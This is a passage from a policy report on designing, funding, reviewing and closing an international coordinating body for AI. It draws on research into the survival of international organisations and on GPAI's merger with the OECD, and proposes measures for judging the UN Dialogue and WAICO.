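> Members' dues shall pay for the secretariat and the yearly comparison of programmes. No member may pay more than 20% of the dues. Gifts may make up no more than 30% of yearly income, and gifts from any one donor, together with its major shareholders and subsidiaries, no more than 10%. The organisation shall publish each gift and its conditions before members vote on it, and shall charge the donor the full cost of administering it. Donors may not choose staff, contractors or findings. Seconded staff may fill no more than one post in ten, may not take instructions from their employer, and may not work on matters that affect it. If the host country refuses entry to anyone invited to a meeting, members may move the meeting at the host's expense.

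The 20% limit can work only once at least five members are paying, and most new bodies depend on a few large gifts in their first year. The founding text should therefore say when the limits begin, perhaps in the third year. Under the 20% limit, China could not pay 31% of the dues. A host that had offered a free building might object to paying for meetings elsewhere, so founders should settle this before they accept the building.

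### Review dates and closure

The UN Panel's experts serve until February 2029, but the last scheduled session of the UN Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly acts, the Panel could publish a report in 2028 with no Dialogue session at which to discuss it.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the New York session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments committed to the Dialogue. Governments can therefore discuss a renewal before the Assembly's next session opens in September. By then they should have two Panel reports and two meetings to judge. That is enough to show who attends and whether anyone uses the reports, but it is early to look for changes in national policy. The Panel's longer term suits research better, and a new body should give its forum and its experts the same end date.

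A review also needs a default outcome in case members cannot agree. The default determines whether opponents must win a vote to close the body or supporters must win one to keep it. The Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum without power to make rules, started in 2006 with a five-year mandate. Governments had to decide to renew it, first for five years and then for ten, before they made it permanent in December 2025. Renewal alone is weak evidence of success, because an ineffective body can also be renewed.

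Closing a body costs money. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled that the member governments did not have to pay these debts, and creditors later settled for part of what they had claimed. A coordinating body for AI and robotics would have a lease and staff contracts to end, and perhaps confidential accident reports to hand over. Its founding text should forbid borrowing, require a reserve for closing costs and name who receives the records.

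### A founding checklist

1. Agree on the tasks, and get written commitments from the members that those tasks cannot do without.
2. Find two years of core funding from more than one source, and an office for the secretariat. Do this before announcing a founding meeting.
3. Choose the lightest legal form that can do the work. If an existing organisation will host the body, agree in writing who keeps the name, the staff and the data if the two separate.
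4. Sign an agreement with the host country on visas, legal protection and the right to meet elsewhere. The founders have most leverage while they can still choose another city.
5. Adopt provisional rules on voting, credentials, gifts and conflicts of interest. Make them lapse after two years unless the larger membership confirms them.
6. Appoint the head of the secretariat through an open competition, after the rules are in place, so that the head does not write them.
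7. Publish the first comparison of programmes within a year, even if it is incomplete. Governments deciding whether to join will want to see some work.
8. Begin treaty negotiations only when members want a task that needs one, and keep the existing body running until the treaty takes effect.
9. Review the tasks after four years, and close the body after six unless members vote to renew it. The two years in between give staff time to correct faults or find other jobs.

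## Checking whether the body works

Members voting on whether to keep a body open need better evidence than its own annual report. Researchers have measured how often international organisations, treaties and partnerships do what their founders wanted, and a reviewer could use the same methods to decide what to count.

### How often international bodies succeed

An international organisation can survive for decades while achieving very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 economic organisations that aimed to free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in any year when it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. If it still met but trade fell short, she called it a "zombie".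 She counted it as dead if the main yearbook of international organisations left it out or described it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

One meeting a year is an easy test to pass, but the trade test can be unfair. The West African group ECOWAS never achieved much on trade, yet it later became an important peacekeeping organisation. Some of the organisations classed as zombies may also have been useful for something other than trade.

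Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real power to act and if their headquarters was in a city where people wanted to work. Gray judged cities by the extra pay the US State Department offers employees for living somewhere difficult, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. This is only a rough proxy for staff quality. The number of rival organisations in a region made no clear difference, which is mildly encouraging for a new body in a field as crowded as AI.

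Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them (about 39%) had ceased to exist. This is far more than Gray's 10%, partly because it counts every organisation that had ended by then, including those that merged or handed over to a successor, while Gray's percentages cover all the years in her data.

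Eilstrup-Sangiovanni combined statistics with historical case studies and found that outside shocks, such as wars and depressions, were a leading immediate reason that international organisations ended. New organisations, those with few members and those without a strong central structure were the most vulnerable. A coordinating body that starts with a dozen governments and a tiny secretariat would have all three weaknesses. But she warns that a large membership may result from an organisation's success as well as protect it. Technical organisations ended at less than half the rate of security organisations.

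Major international organisations end much less often than minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identifies only 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas), some withdrawals speed an organisation's death, but the exit of a dominant regional power can lead the remaining members to reform it.

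In an analysis published in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers, Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced the intended results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

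That title overstates the evidence. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and 224 studies can cover only a small fraction of them. Some treaties may also have effects that nobody has measured well, as Poirier and Hoffman partly acknowledge.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. This is discouraging for a coordinating body, which can publish reports and hold meetings but cannot impose penalties. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also seemed to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators weakened the text to get everyone's agreement.

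Partnerships between governments, companies and civil society have a poor record too. More than 340 of them registered with the UN after the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that after more than five years about 38% had produced little or nothing measurable, and another 86 were active in ways not directly connected to their stated goals. Together, these two groups made up 211 partnerships, or over 60% of the total.

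Only 30% of the partnerships seemed to have staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan, so many were probably little more than announcements. Gavi and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, were among the successes. Pattberg and Widerberg list nine conditions for success, including precise goals, lasting funding and regular monitoring. They drew the list from earlier research and checked it with large civil society organisations, so it reflects expert opinion more than tested findings.

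*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) offers a simpler method than Gray's earlier trade test. A reviewer compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past and decides whether it is in a state of life, stagnation, change or decline. The body that ran the Marshall Plan in Europe shows why the past matters. Founded in 1948, it lost its main purpose when the American money ran out. In the late 1950s its members kept meeting but achieved little, and a strict reviewer in 1958 might have closed it. The members then used those meetings to turn it into the OECD, which began work in 1961.

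Gray also advises reviewers to find out why output is low. More staff will not help if governments don't want the body to act, but may be what the secretariat needs if governments want action it cannot deliver. She stresses that an active organisation is not necessarily effective, so effectiveness needs a separate test.

### How far this applies to AI

The partnership results probably apply best to a coordinating body for AI, because those partnerships were voluntary, had mixed membership and could not penalise anyone. The treaty results are more relevant to a body that sets rules. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because a treaty on child labour has an outcome that researchers can count in many countries, while a treaty on advanced AI might aim to prevent an accident that has never happened.

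Gray's trade test has no obvious equivalent in AI. Economists can estimate how much two countries would normally trade, but nobody can say how many AI programmes would be duplicated without a coordinating body. Most of these studies also follow organisations over years or decades, which may be too slow to catch an AI body that keeps meeting and publishing on schedule while its advice falls a generation of models behind.

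Morse (2025) warns that designers of new institutions rely too much on a few famous models, such as the IPCC and the IAEA, and overlook differences in politics and in what states want. Borrowing a success rate from another field risks overlooking the same differences.

### The record of the Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is the AI field's longest-running example of governments and outside experts working together. Canada and France originally proposed it as an "International Panel on AI", modelled on the IPCC. The United States stayed out until 2020, when it joined partly to shape the new body and isolate China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the name change to the first Trump administration, which wanted no association with climate change.

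GPAI's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the innovation group, 18 of the 33 experts came from industry, ten from science and three from government, according to the OECD's *2023 GPAI Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025).

The groups produced reports, recommendations and practical projects, including advice to governments on AI and climate change in 2021 and principles for fair work with AI in 2022. But governments had not committed to any of this. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions, not those of GPAI or its members. Brookings describes a "dearth of useful outputs" and contrasts it with the OECD, which over the same period produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems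 and work on tracking incidents. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many governments or companies used GPAI's work, so it is hard to tell how fair this criticism is.

The Brookings article gives three reasons for the trouble:

- **Structure.** Centres in Montreal and Paris organised nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control.
- **Money.** To attract members, the founders led them to expect small or voluntary contributions. The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover.
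- **Purpose.** Experts thought they were there to recommend policy. Several governments, including the United States, wanted them only to supply technical tools for carrying it out.

The immediate cause of the merger was the expiry of an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat. The agreement was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old one by six months while a working group of 18 members looked for a solution. The plan GPAI sent to ministers described two options, which were to move the secretariat out of the OECD or to merge with the OECD's own AI programme (GPAI, 2024). Members chose the merger, which was meant to end the cost of running two overlapping secretariats.

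All members of the merged partnership have equal standing, whether or not they belong to the OECD. Business, civil society, unions and technical experts attend its main meetings as non-voting observers. They can also propose agenda items in the steering group, which prepares decisions but does not make them. Experts may still run projects that governments have not approved, but under a separate brand and without the partnership's money. These rules settled the old argument about purpose largely in the governments' favour.

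The merged partnership's promise to include poorer countries is easier to check. In July 2024 the partnership said it would seek new members, especially low- and middle-income countries (Science|Business, 2024). In February 2026 ministers praised the merger as a success and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members (GPAI, 2026). Both are high-income countries.

### Five measures for a reviewer

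GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years while struggling to produce useful work, so a reviewer who counted only members would have judged it a success. The measures below are harder to meet through diplomacy alone, although staff and members could game all of them.

| Measure | Failure it can expose | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signatories that have ratified, and share of members that have paid in full and on time | Governments like the ceremony but not the commitment | Set dues close to zero, or stop listing signatories that never ratify |
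| Speaking time, and agenda items proposed and accepted, for each group | One government or industry runs the meetings | Give outsiders long slots in sessions where nobody decides anything |
| Days from a warning to a public response | Warnings reach nobody who can act | Issue only easy warnings, or count an acknowledgement as a response |
| Outputs that other organisations adopt | Reports go unread | Ask friendly members to endorse texts that change nothing |
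| Duplicated programmes that organisations merge or drop | The body has become one more duplicate | List trivial overlaps, or count costs that have only moved elsewhere |

A measure of response time has to include warnings that nobody answered, and it should count a refusal with reasons as a response. Suppose a body issues ten warnings. Six get a response, after 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 days, and four still have none after a year. The average for the six is 45 days, but the median for all ten is 65 days. The reviewer should also report that 40% got no response.

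Speaking time is now easy to measure because software can transcribe a meeting and add up the minutes for each delegation. But speaking time alone is a poor measure of influence, so the reviewer should also follow a sample of proposals from each group to see which ones changed the final text.

Adoption of a body's text is better evidence that the body works when the adopter had no part in writing it. The G20 based its 2019 AI principles on the OECD's, and GPAI then used the OECD principles as its foundation. These adoptions are weaker evidence because many of the same governments belonged to all three groups. A reviewer should ask adopters what they changed as a result.

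The GPAI merger is a rare documented case of removing duplication. It combined two secretariats into one and brought ten expert groups on overlapping subjects, such as "data governance" and "data and privacy", into a single expert community. The plan also cut the yearly fee for members outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000. But most of the merged secretariat's funding was to come from the OECD's core budget, so other governments would pay some of what those members saved.

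The founders should define these measures before the first meeting and record the starting position, including a list of existing overlaps. Otherwise the secretariat can choose whichever figures have improved by the time of the review. Someone outside the secretariat should do the counting and publish the data along with the conclusions. A small body could pay a university to do this for a few weeks each year.

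### The UN Dialogue and WAICO in December 2026

| Measure | UN Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification and payment | Does not apply, as there is no treaty and no dues. Delegations from 163 of 193 member states (84%) attended. | Two of 38 founding states (5%) have approved the agreement. Payment: too early, as the Council has not set dues. |
| Speaking time and agenda | Outsiders co-chaired all four thematic discussions. Speaking time: no published count. | Companies, unions and NGOs cannot be observers. Balance between governments: too early. |
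| Warning to response | The clock started with the UN Panel's report in July 2026. Result: too early. | Too early |
| Outputs adopted by others | Too early, as governments will negotiate the first "common understandings" for 2027. | Too early |
| Duplication removed | No known case | No known case |

Even the available figures are easy to misread. WAICO's 5% ratification rate is weak evidence of failure, because its founders signed only in July and many legislatures take more than a year to ratify anything. The same rate in July 2028 would be much stronger evidence. The 84% attendance at the Dialogue shows that governments were curious enough to send someone to Geneva, which is much easier than changing a policy.

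Andy Burnham proposed his "Manchester Compact" about five months after the Panel's warning about safeguards. The timing alone does not show that the Panel prompted the proposal. A reviewer would need evidence from the British officials who drafted it before recording it as a response to the warning.

Gray's newer method does not help yet either, because neither body is old enough for its present to be compared with its past. In her 2018 study, Gray counted every organisation as alive in the year it was founded, so a reviewer would learn nothing about WAICO from that label.

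The Dialogue's second session, in May 2027, will allow the first comparison between sessions. A reviewer could check whether the same governments return and send people of similar rank, how long each group speaks, and whether any proposal from outside government reaches the "common understandings". The equivalent test for WAICO has to wait for the Council's first meetings. The minutes, if the Council publishes them, should show how many agenda items came from members other than China. Checking payments will take longer, because members must first receive a bill, and a year must then pass before the records show who has paid.
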